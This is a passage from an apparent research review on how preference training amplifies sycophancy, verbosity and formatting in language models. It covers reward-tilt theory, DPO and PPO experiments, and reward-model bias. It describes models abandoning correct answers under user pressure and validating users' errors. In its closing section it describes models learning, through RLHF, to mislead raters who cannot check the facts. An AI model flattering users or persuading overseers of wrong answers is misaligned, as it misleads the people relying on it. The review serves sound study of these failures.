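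These differences are also very small beside the 50-point gap in validation between models and people. Training may enlarge a slight preference, but the rejected answers also validated users a third of the time, so raters often had to choose between two comforting answers. Much of the models' sycophancy probably comes from something other than raters' preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. On the ELEPHANT tests, the models' average sycophancy rose from 41–53% before fine-tuning to 75–84% after the supervised stage. Preference tuning then changed it by four points or less, and lowered it in two of the three models. Across nine comparisons, including two other tests of sycophancy, preference tuning raised the score in only four, by an average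 of 4.2 points.

Preference tuning can still have a large effect when the comparisons consistently favour one behaviour. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to fine-tune a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on pairs of answers. In each pair, the preferred answer validated the user only if people had done so in reply to the same prompt. The original model validated users 59 points more often than people did. On requests it had not seen in training, the tuned model did so 12 points less often than people. Similar training made the model's advice about as direct as human advice, but hardly changed how often it accepted the user's framing. Ordinary preference data may therefore have a modest effect on validation because their signal is weak and inconsistent.

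### The rater's role and instructions

All three analyses of human preferences used HH-RLHF, but their results seem to disagree, probably because they measured different things. Agreement with the user was among the best predictors in the regression and had a margin of 10.6 points in the audit, yet preferred and rejected answers differed by only one point in emotional validation. Only about one HH-RLHF answer in twenty offered emotional validation, which left little room for a difference. Answers that agree or disagree with something the user believes or wants are much more common.

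Across the datasets, raters reward truthfulness and usually prefer a well-explained correction, and much of the agreement they reward is warranted. The evidence that people generally prefer flattery to truth is therefore weak. There is better evidence that raters do not reliably penalise agreement with a user who is wrong. A reward model trained on their choices is unlikely to penalise sycophancy much, even if it does not strongly reward it.

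The rater's role probably affects which answer they prefer. Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own prompts, gave the most support to agreement with invalid moral claims. The HH-RLHF workers, who only imagined themselves as the user, gave much less, and Community Alignment's annotators gave none. A person in the middle of a quarrel might vote for the answer that takes their side, when a stranger would notice that it was unfair to the other party. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and raters, and no study here gave the same pairs of answers to raters in different roles.

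Instructions can reverse a preference within a single dataset. One half of HH-RLHF is meant to make models helpful and the other to make them harmless. In the helpful half, 79% of preferred answers accepted the user's framing, compared with 60% of rejected ones. In the harmless half, the figures were 31% and 49%. These differences cancel out when the halves are combined, which is why Cheng and colleagues found no overall difference in framing. Raters also preferred more direct answers in the helpful half and much less direct ones in the harmless half. Part of the contrast comes from the prompts, because the harmless half contains many requests that a model ought to refuse, and a refusal counts as rejecting the user's framing.

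The best-controlled evidence about instructions comes from a reward model rather than from people. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for accuracy in front of each conversation, the reward model selected less sycophantic answers, although its parameters and the candidate answers stayed the same. None of these studies ran the equivalent test with human raters, in which half would get the usual instructions and half would be told to put accuracy before agreement.

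## How training amplifies agreement with the user

Training against a reward model can turn a slight preference among raters into a large change in behaviour. Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a prompt agree with the user's false belief and 60% correct it, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.2 points higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this means raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, a bias that would be hard to spot in a few dozen comparisons. Training with an optimisation strength of β = 5 raises the share of agreeing answers from 40% to 64%.

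The ideal solution of the training objective multiplies the odds of agreeing with the user rather than correcting them by exp(5 × 0.2), or about 2.7. The model initially agrees 40% of the time, so its odds of agreement rise from 0.67 to 1.81, and it ends up agreeing 64% of the time. If it had initially agreed only 2% of the time, the same factor would have raised its odds from 0.020 to 0.055, and it would have ended up agreeing 5.3% of the time.

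### What decides the direction

Shapira and colleagues prove a general rule that covers this example. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Under the ideal solution, the new share of agreement is the old average of A × exp(βr) divided by Z, and Z is the old average of exp(βr). Subtracting the old share gives

new share − old share = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z

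The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, over the starting model's answers. It is positive when agreeing answers have a higher average weight, exp(βr), than correcting ones, and only then does training increase agreement. Since A takes only two values, the change also equals

p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting share of agreement, m₁ is the average weight of agreeing answers and m₀ that of correcting ones. The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose works by closing the gap between m₁ and m₀.

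The factor p(1 − p) is 0.24 for the model that starts at 40% and about 0.02 for the one that starts at 2%. Shapira and colleagues point out that it is close to zero when a model is confident in what it knows regardless of what the user believes, so firm knowledge limits amplification. But with β = 20 instead of 5, the model that started at 2% would agree 53% of the time. The same factor also makes it harder to train a model out of agreeing too often. If a model starts by agreeing 98% of the time and the reward favours corrections by 0.2 points, β = 5 lowers agreement only to 95%.

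When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately β × p(1 − p) × the reward tilt, where the reward tilt is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. Only the sign of the tilt then determines whether agreement rises or falls. The change over a whole set of prompts is the average of the changes on each prompt, so a few prompts with a large tilt can outweigh many with a small tilt in the other direction. Optimisation can also reduce one kind of sycophancy while increasing another, as it did in the experiments by Sharma and colleagues.

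### Rare answers with extreme scores

Under stronger optimisation, average rewards no longer determine whether agreement becomes more common, because exp(βr) grows so fast that a few high-scoring answers can outweigh all the others. Shapira and colleagues construct an example. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.2, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1%, perhaps those with an unusually clear explanation, score 1. Agreement then scores 0.19 higher on average. If 40% of answers agree at the start, that share rises to 44% with β = 1 but falls to 2% with β = 10, because nearly all the answers are then corrections that score 1.

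Training can also increase agreement when corrections score higher on average than agreeing answers. If every correction scores 0.2 and a rare, very persuasive kind of agreement scores 1, training with β = 10 raises agreement from 40% to 95%. A developer who compares only average rewards could therefore wrongly predict that agreement will fall.

Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule, which here describes the actual procedure rather than an ideal solution. Let U be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Keeping the highest-scoring of N samples multiplies the given answer's probability by N × U^(N−1), so the change in agreement is N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)). With N = 16, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, while the median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Only the ranking matters, so if every agreeing answer outscores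 every correction, even narrowly, N = 16 raises agreement from 2% to 28%.

### From raters' choices to the reward

The reward tilt comes from raters' comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Each pair has a log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and these log-odds can be averaged over the pairs that the starting model would produce. Shapira and colleagues prove that this average has the same sign as the reward tilt if the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity. Under those conditions the average equals the tilt, because each pair's log-odds is the difference between the two answers' reward scores.

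A majority preference for agreement does not guarantee a positive tilt. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers are mild and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons. But the log-odds of winning are +0.41 for each mild answer and −4.6 for each fawning one, so the average is −0.09 and the tilt favours correction.

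In this example, though, the negative tilt does little to stop agreement from rising, because training can drop the fawning answers and keep the mild ones. With β = 5, agreement rises from 40% to 82%. The sign of the tilt matches the direction of change only while β is below about 0.1. The counterexample shows that average reward and majority preference can conflict, but it is a poor reason to expect raters' dislike of gross flattery to keep agreement down.

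Real preferences may also fail to fit the Bradley–Terry model, which requires log-odds to add up along a chain of comparisons. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which the raters' average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting rewards favour correction by 0.07. They also prove that the fitted rewards favour agreement whenever the raters' bias is large enough relative to the error in the fit. If all the probabilities are between 10% and 90%, and the fitted probabilities are off by an average of one percentage point, any bias above 0.11 is enough.

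These results assume exact optimisation and a perfect reward model. Actual training stops early, uses a finite model, and may find answers that the reward model overrates for reasons unrelated to agreement. The theory therefore explains what a tilt does, but can't predict how much sycophancy a particular training run will add.

The theory also doesn't explain why raters would favour agreement. Some may find it kinder, while others may share the user's misconception and choose the answer they believe. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this second cause is strongest when the rater also wrote the prompt, as with the thumbs-up data behind OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025. They also conjecture that independent raters would produce less sycophantic models, but they tested neither claim.

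### Tests on public reward models

To find out how common a positive tilt is, Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. Their prompts came from the tests by Sharma and colleagues in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the assistant's. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user's stance and 64 when instructed to put factual accuracy first.

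The agreeing answers had a higher average score than the corrections on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The corrections scored higher on most prompts, which fits the evidence that raters generally value truth. But on the other 30 to 40%, training pushes the model towards agreeing with the user's error.

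The estimate is rough. The two instructions may have changed the answers' style as well as their position, and the researchers did not control for length or for how encouraging the answers sounded. In some prompts the user suggested the correct answer, and at least one prompt, about the assistant's favourite colour, had no correct answer. Part of the measured tilt toward agreement may therefore have nothing to do with false beliefs.

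The team then sorted the prompts by the sign of their tilt and applied best-of-N sampling to a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on the prompts with a positive tilt and less often on the others, as the theory predicts. Some success was likely because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. The result is still useful because the tilt was measured on answers written for that purpose, yet it also predicted how selection would change another model's ordinary answers. A Llama 3 model was also more sycophantic after PPO than before it, though comparing one pair of models is not enough to establish that the tilt was the cause.

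### Whether AI judges avoid the problem

If the bias comes from human raters, replacing them might remove it. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for using feedback from rules or models instead. But someone still has to tell an AI judge what a good answer is, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant instructions could bring the bias back. They started with a catalogue of 3,602 values and groups of values seen in real conversations with AI, and deliberately selected 20 entries that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as empathy, courtesy and mentorship.

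The prompt Claude Opus used to write a grading rubric for each value did not mention sycophancy, but several of the rubrics came close to making it a criterion. The rubric for social harmony, for example, favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had an opposite rubric, with instructions for the judge to put accuracy or honest criticism ahead of the value.

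The researchers then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, under each of the 40 rubrics. For every prompt, the model wrote eight answers, an AI judge graded them from 1 to 5, and the algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), reinforced those that scored above the group's average. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases, compared with 36.93% under the opposite rubrics and 37.89% under a neutral one. For all 20 values, the rubric that emphasised the value produced more inappropriate agreement than its opposite. The average gap grew from 0.34 percentage points after ten steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000.

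A gap of three points is small, given that the team chose the values to produce an effect and that some rubrics almost prohibited disagreement. The rubric for user compliance penalised any answer that corrected the user's claims, yet its gap was only 3.7 points. The largest gap, for supportiveness, was 6 points. The starting model probably matters more than the rubric, since inappropriate agreement was still 38% even with the neutral judge. Longer training or a larger model might give a different result.

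Bhattacharjee and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values. Emphasising self-expression increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising clinical precision or realistic expectations reduced it. AI judges therefore do not inevitably reward sycophancy, but a rubric can lead them to reward it even if sycophancy is not mentioned.

A rubric that discourages sycophancy may not be enough to prevent it either. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to rank answers according to the long list of principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. They then fitted a weight to each of 89 separately scored behaviours, much as Sharma and colleagues had done with human choices. A grader scored sycophancy by checking whether the answer changed when the user's opinion was removed from the prompt. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, sycophancy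 got a positive weight, although the principles discourage it. One weight among 89 overlapping behaviours is hard to interpret on its own, but it makes the problem visible before training starts.

### What earlier training contributes

Preference tuning multiplies the starting model's odds of agreeing with the user, so earlier training stages matter even if the raters' bias causes the increase. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that most of the sycophancy in three open models was already present after the supervised stage. Earlier, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that larger versions of Google's PaLM models repeated the user's opinion more often, and that supervised training on instructions increased this further without any human comparisons.

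Other studies find that sycophancy begins later in training, partly because they measure different behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions, and distinguished deferring to a claim in the prompt from giving up an answer when the user objects. Models that had only learned to predict text already deferred to claims, and deferred more to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. But they mostly kept their answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every fine-tuned version gave up correct answers more often than the model it came from.

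*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that models without fine-tuning generally resisted repeated pressure longer, but it found no clear difference on questions with a false premise. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further and conclude that most of this susceptibility comes from fine-tuning, even when the pressure is only a casual hint in the prompt.

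The experiments by Yao and colleagues also show that firm knowledge protects a model less after the user objects to its answer. They measured firmness as the log-odds of the model's own answer over the one the user suggests. When "I think the answer is X" came with the question, fine-tuned models switched to the wrong answer on 12–52% of questions they had got right, and seldom on those they held most firmly. When the same sentence came as a reply to the model's answer, they switched on 61–100%. Every fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 then abandoned all the answers in its firmest fifth, though the fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 still kept most of the answers in its own. In the theory, p is the chance of agreement in the actual conversation, so a model can know a fact well and still have a high p once the user objects.

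Huang and Cai (*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2026) followed 30 series of models through 741 stages of training and found both behaviours in most series before fine-tuning. Their test makes it easier for a model to give way, because the researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict, mostly on moral questions, and the model might never have chosen it. The boundary between pretraining and fine-tuning is also blurred. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion on the chance of abandoning the verdict rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, when developers added data containing instructions to a late phase of pretraining. Later fine-tuning changed the effect by a median of 11 points, raising it in some series and lowering it in others.

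Preference tuning can still make a model much more sycophantic. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, challenged OLMo 3 7B on 1,000 factual questions it had answered correctly. The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after the supervised stage and 32% after direct preference optimisation (DPO). The table also includes results from Yang and colleagues, who used arguments and citations as well as plain disagreement, and separately tested agreement with users' opinions. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

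| Test | Model | After supervised stage | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short challenges (Blank and colleagues) | OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 32% |
| Escalating rebuttals (Yang and colleagues) | OLMo 3 7B | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Escalating rebuttals | Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Escalating rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| Users' opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Users' opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 84.8% | 92.0% |
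| Users' opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 91.8% | 91.8% |

The effect of preference tuning on how readily a model gives in to the user varies with the model and the test. For OLMo 3, the two teams found a change in the same direction but of different sizes. The rebuttals were strong enough to change the supervised model's answer most of the time, so they may have hidden a change that shorter challenges revealed. For Tülu 3, preference tuning made the model slightly less likely to give in in both teams' tests, and Yao and colleagues found the same.

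Blank and colleagues traced much of the OLMo increase to how its developers built the comparisons. In half the data, every preferred answer came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and every rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely to give way when challenged. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels cut it to 0.6%. When the team retrained Tülu 3 on pairs built this way, its rate more than doubled.

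Almost none of the OLMo comparisons involved a user correcting the assistant, and the researchers found no open sycophancy in those that did. But DPO rewards whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, and here that apparently included traces of the large model's tendency to give in to users. Training on pairs that an AI judge chose from the answers of 23 models raised the rate of sycophancy by less than half as much as training on the full dataset. Preference training can therefore make a model more sycophantic even if no human rater favors agreement.

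Preference data may also influence the supervised stage. Yang and colleagues estimate that their three models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many supervised examples as preference examples, and the data sources most strongly associated with sycophancy were all supervised. However, larger models that had already been through preference tuning wrote many of the supervised examples. Some of the sycophancy from the supervised stage may therefore come from another developer's preference data, though the public training records are not enough to determine how much.

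## How training amplifies length and formatting

Training can amplify a slight preference for long or heavily formatted answers, just as it can amplify one for agreement. The preference for length and formatting is easier to trace from the data to the finished model, because a program can count words, list items and bold phrases, and no one has to judge whether an answer is true.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared the length and formatting of preferred and rejected answers in about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena. Preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Preferred answers also contained more bold text, lists and exclamation marks, and more often opened with a word such as "Sure". In comparisons that GPT-4 had judged for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat models, preferred answers averaged 325 words and rejected ones 239. Unlike the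 human voters, GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links.

These averages can't show that anyone likes length for its own sake, since a better answer may need more words. To isolate the effect of format, the team built 200 pairs for each feature by taking answers that had it and making copies without it. AI judges and reward models then chose between the two versions. The table shows how often each judge or reward model chose the formatted version, counting a tie as half a win. It gives two values for two of the list figures because the paper's summary and its detailed breakdown disagree.

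| Judge or reward model | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 71% or 76% | 87% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99% | 89% | 97% |
| Pairwise-model | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50% or 82% | 26.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version in 80% of pairs, rated 19% as ties and chose the plain version in 1%. Nearly all the other models favoured bold text too, but they differed widely on emojis, so these preferences probably depend on the training data. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to reduce other biases, has a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists.

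The 50% standard suits bold text better than lists. Removing bold doesn't change the words or their order, but turning a list of ten steps into a paragraph can make them harder to follow, so some of the preference for lists may be justified. The figures also don't measure the size of the difference. A reward model that always gave bold text an extra thousandth of a point would score 100% on this test, but such a small bonus would hardly affect PPO.

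These judges date from 2023 and 2024. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) varies the writing style of research proposals while keeping their content fixed, and finds that style still sways AI judges.

### How little biased data it takes

Zhang and colleagues then tested how easily a reward model develops such a preference. They removed answers containing bold text or lists from UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons labelled by GPT-4. A reward model trained on the rest chose the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one was the same answer without it. The preference for lists rose to 71.5% when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% at 0.7%, which is at most about 500 pairs. With the same 0.7% share of biased pairs, the preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%.

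So few pairs can have such a large effect because the list is the only difference between the two answers. The reward model can fit the label only by scoring lists higher, whereas an ordinary pair has many differences that could explain the label. The filtering had also removed most of the examples that might have counteracted this bias. Ordinary datasets have lists among both the preferred and the rejected answers, so such pairs would probably have to make up more than 0.7% of the data to produce the same bias.

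Reward models can also detect formatting easily, without the subject knowledge needed to judge whether a claim is true. *SteerRM* (2026) identifies internal features of reward models that respond to formatting, including one for the asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown, the plain-text code that chat programs display as formatting. These features appear in early layers and are similar across models.

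### What DPO and PPO did with the reward

Zhang and colleagues used four of these reward models to train a Llama 3 chat model that already used a lot of bold text and lists. The model wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, and DPO trained it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. Bold text and lists became more common with all four reward models, even the one trained without any biased pairs. This may be because lists in the model's ordinary answers tend to come with more points and detail, and a reward model that is indifferent to lists may still reward the detail.

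The team's second experiment used a Llama 3 model that had been through only the supervised stage and rarely used bold text. They trained it against a reward model biased towards both bold text and lists. Offline DPO used only answers from the starting model, iterative DPO used new answers from the latest model in each of three rounds, and PPO used new answers throughout. The last two rows show models that other teams trained from the same starting point with larger preference datasets and without these added pairs. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 as the judge and statistically corrects for length. The last column shows accuracy on school mathematics.

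| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Win rate | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| Another team's iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% | 82.1% |
| Another team's PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% | 74.1% |

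Iterative DPO made bold text about 70 times as common, while math scores rose by less than four points and scores on a coding test hardly changed. The win rate more than tripled, but it is hard to know how much of that was real improvement, because GPT-4 tends to rate answers with bold text higher and the win rate is corrected only for length. The other teams' models changed in the same direction, so this kind of drift can happen without deliberately biased data.

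Format is easier to change than content. A model can put almost any answer into bullet points, and doing so raises the reward by the same amount whether the question is about tax law or dinosaurs. A better answer about tax law requires specific facts that the model may not have, and learning them would not improve its answers about dinosaurs.

Training on fresh answers makes the drift worse because it gives the reward model more formatted answers to reward. If every answer had the same chance of containing bold text, only about 2% of prompts would have any among five answers at the starting rate of 0.37%, so few comparisons could teach the model to use it. That share would rise to 19% at a rate of 4.2%, the rate after offline DPO, and to 79% at a rate of 26.9%. Consistent with this, one round of iterative DPO on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as offline DPO on 60,000, and the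 later rounds added more.

But fresh answers may not explain the whole difference. Zhang and colleagues also reset the reference model after each round, so each round penalised only drift from the latest model. In the ideal solution, each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(βr) before rescaling. Three rounds against the same reward multiply it by exp(3βr), the same as tripling the optimisation strength. If one round made the odds of bold text five times as high, three would make them 125 times as high. PPO also drifted further than offline DPO, but it started with a smaller penalty coefficient, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh answers either.

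### How much of the reward was length

Training can raise a model's reward almost entirely by making its answers longer. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons: human judgements from WebGPT, upvotes on technical questions at Stack Exchange, and synthetic conversations called RLCD. They sorted the answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. This rise, which longer answers can't explain, accounted for 53% of the total gain on Stack Exchange, 27% on RLCD and only 2% on WebGPT, where the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words).

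The WebGPT figure is less certain than it looks because the answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. With a drift penalty three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more, but the share of the gain not explained by length rose to only 15%.

The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded an answer only for being close to a target length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

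AI judges preferred the length-trained model to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, close to the 58% and 63% for the model trained with a real reward model. The judges' preference for length doesn't fully explain this. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the WebGPT starting model, those answers were longer than the length-trained model's (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to add length by being more descriptive.

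The reward model favoured longer answers much more strongly than the WebGPT raters did. Always choosing the longer answer would match the raters' choices only 55.7% of the time, yet the correlation between length and the reward model's scores was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model's predictions were close to 50/50 on most training pairs. Its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. When quality is hard to learn from noisy choices, a reward model can end up relying on a pattern that is easier to learn, such as length.

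Length matters more in some datasets than in others. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that in HH-RLHF, length and other simple features had weak effects on their own, though combinations of them influenced the reward.

### A larger model and a newer dataset

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators, some of them specialists in science, programming or particular languages. Preferred answers were 9–19% longer than rejected ones in the English parts of the data and 4% longer in the multilingual part. The NVIDIA team trained two reward models, one on the English parts and one on the multilingual part, and used each to train a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B with reinforcement learning. The table gives averages for the copies' answers to Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts,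 and the score an AI judge gave them.

| | Before training | English reward model | Multilingual reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 3,020 | 10,203 | 2,946 |
| Headings | 0.6 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| Bold phrases | 5.5 | 20.1 | 4.8 |
| List items | 10.2 | 23.7 | 8.4 |
| Arena Hard score | 62.4 | 87.0 | 69.8 |

A length difference of 9–19% in the data led to answers more than three times as long. Preferred answers in the English data averaged about 1,800 to 2,300 characters, so by the end of training the reward model was scoring answers far longer than most it had learned from. Wang and colleagues attribute the growth to online reinforcement learning, which lets the policy keep exploiting a preference beyond the range of the data.

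With the multilingual reward model, length hardly changed and only headings became more common. Headings also had the largest relative difference in the multilingual data, where preferred answers had 3.6 times as many as rejected ones. The score still rose by seven points, so a model can score higher with an AI judge without writing more. The English reward model produced a much larger gain, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from better content and how much from the judge's preference for length and layout.

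### When form beats accuracy

Longer false answers can also beat shorter true ones. For *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), GPT-4 answered 40 general questions in 12 ways that differed in length, grammar and factual errors. Crowd-workers, a group of experts and two AI models compared the answers, and their choices gave each type an Elo rating, as in chess. Crowd-workers rated 100-word answers with several major errors at 1025 and correct 50-word answers at 970, so the false answer would be expected to win 58% of the time. Some of the errors were obvious, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day for stress.

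The experts reversed this order, with ratings of 892 and 1029, though they judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs. GPT-4 also marked down major errors, but it rated long answers with several minor errors at 1206 and short correct ones at 1096. When Wu and Aji asked it to judge accuracy alone, it rated the short correct answers higher, by 1158 to 993, so it had not simply missed the errors. They had originally asked for one overall judgement of helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, so extra detail could make up for a mistake. Even when asked about accuracy separately, the crowd-workers gave almost the same rating to short answers with several major errors as to short correct ones.

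### Telling useful formatting from excess

Numbered steps help a cook, a table can help someone compare phone contracts, and a beginner may need an explanation that an expert would skip. Singhal and colleagues accept that rewarding length can be legitimate, because a longer answer may be more informative.

Wang and colleagues defend some of their model's extra text on these grounds. The model trained with the English reward model was asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing melodies with letters. It wrote a tune, but also explained the notation, recommended software and gave tips on composing. The researchers argue that this suits beginners and that other readers can skip it. But the explanation wrongly calls the last note a whole note, a mistake that a beginner might not catch. In the notation the model had just explained, the note lasts only half that long.

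Every added claim is another chance to be wrong, including when AI judges score answers with rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers met more of the criteria for including something, but did no better on the criteria for leaving something out. These results are correlational and do not establish that the rubrics caused the growth.

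Bold type can guide a reader through a page, but it doesn't help in a three-word answer. In one AlpacaEval example from Zhang and colleagues, the prompt asked for the category of a news headline. Both answers were "Arts & Culture", and GPT-4 preferred the one in bold.

RM-Bench, a test for reward models, gives stronger evidence of bias. It has three versions of each answer: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the hard comparisons pair a correct answer with a wrong one that is longer or more heavily formatted. Length and formatting could not help the reader enough to justify choosing the wrong answer. When both answers were short, the English reward model of Wang and colleagues chose the correct one 84.6% of the time. This fell to 59.8% when the wrong answer was long and to 54.9% when it also had Markdown. The multilingual reward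 model's accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 76.7%.

When there is no single correct answer, users' votes can help show whether a reward model favors length. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses Arena votes in which the user preferred one answer over another that was at least 30% longer and had at least as much Markdown. A reward model that picks the longer answer in these cases is rewarding length that the user did not want. But a vote is only an opinion, and none of these studies measured whether formatting helped people understand an answer or act on it.

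A reward model can also favor brevity too strongly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems by padding correct answers from an average of 171 words to 477. The padded answers were still correct, so the padding should not have changed how often a reward model chose them over wrong ones. An older reward model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer ones, trained on data meant to remove the preference for length, chose it less often, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a similar result, in which two methods of reducing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

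In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured excess length in finished models. They wrote 304 prompts that need only a very short reply, such as "Who wrote 1984?", and counted the characters each model used beyond the shortest sufficient answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest overall score of 76 models, with a typical excess of 23 characters. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had an excess of 87 and still ranked ninth. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 across 57 models, which could easily be chance. Recent models can be brief on simple factual questions, where GPT-5 exceeded the minimum by less than nine characters.

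Answers to benchmark questions have grown much faster. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that average output length was increasing about 2.2-fold a year in ordinary models and fivefold in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Much of that text may be reasoning that helps the model reach the right answer, so the growth can't be attributed to raters' preference for long answers.

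## When raters cannot check the facts

Raters can easily see that an answer is long or full of bullet points, but they often can't tell whether it is true, only whether it is convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes three rewards. The first is correctness, which is what developers want. The second is approval, which is how a person with limited time judges the answer. The third is the training reward, an automatic estimate of that judgment, usually produced by a reward model. Training directly increases only the third.

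Suppose a model guesses the answers to two-choice questions about a story, is right half the time, and argues for each choice. A fifth of its arguments are polished and the rest are clumsy. Raters who can't check the story accept polished arguments 70% of the time and clumsy ones 40% of the time, whether or not the answer is right, so they accept 46% of wrong answers. A reward model trained on their verdicts scores polished arguments higher, say by one point. With β = 3, training raises the share of polished arguments from 20% to 83%, and raters then accept 65% of wrong answers, although the model is still right only half the time.

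Nobody in this example is careless, and the model needs no plan to deceive. Training favours polish because polish predicts approval.

The training reward can also rise if the model finds text that the reward model overrates but any person would reject. Wen and colleagues consider this less harmful because people who recognise a bad answer can reject it.

### An experiment with three-minute raters

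Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, to test whether ordinary training misleads people. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. The team kept that answer and the most tempting wrong one, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to pick one and argue for it, first by imitating existing arguments and then with PPO.

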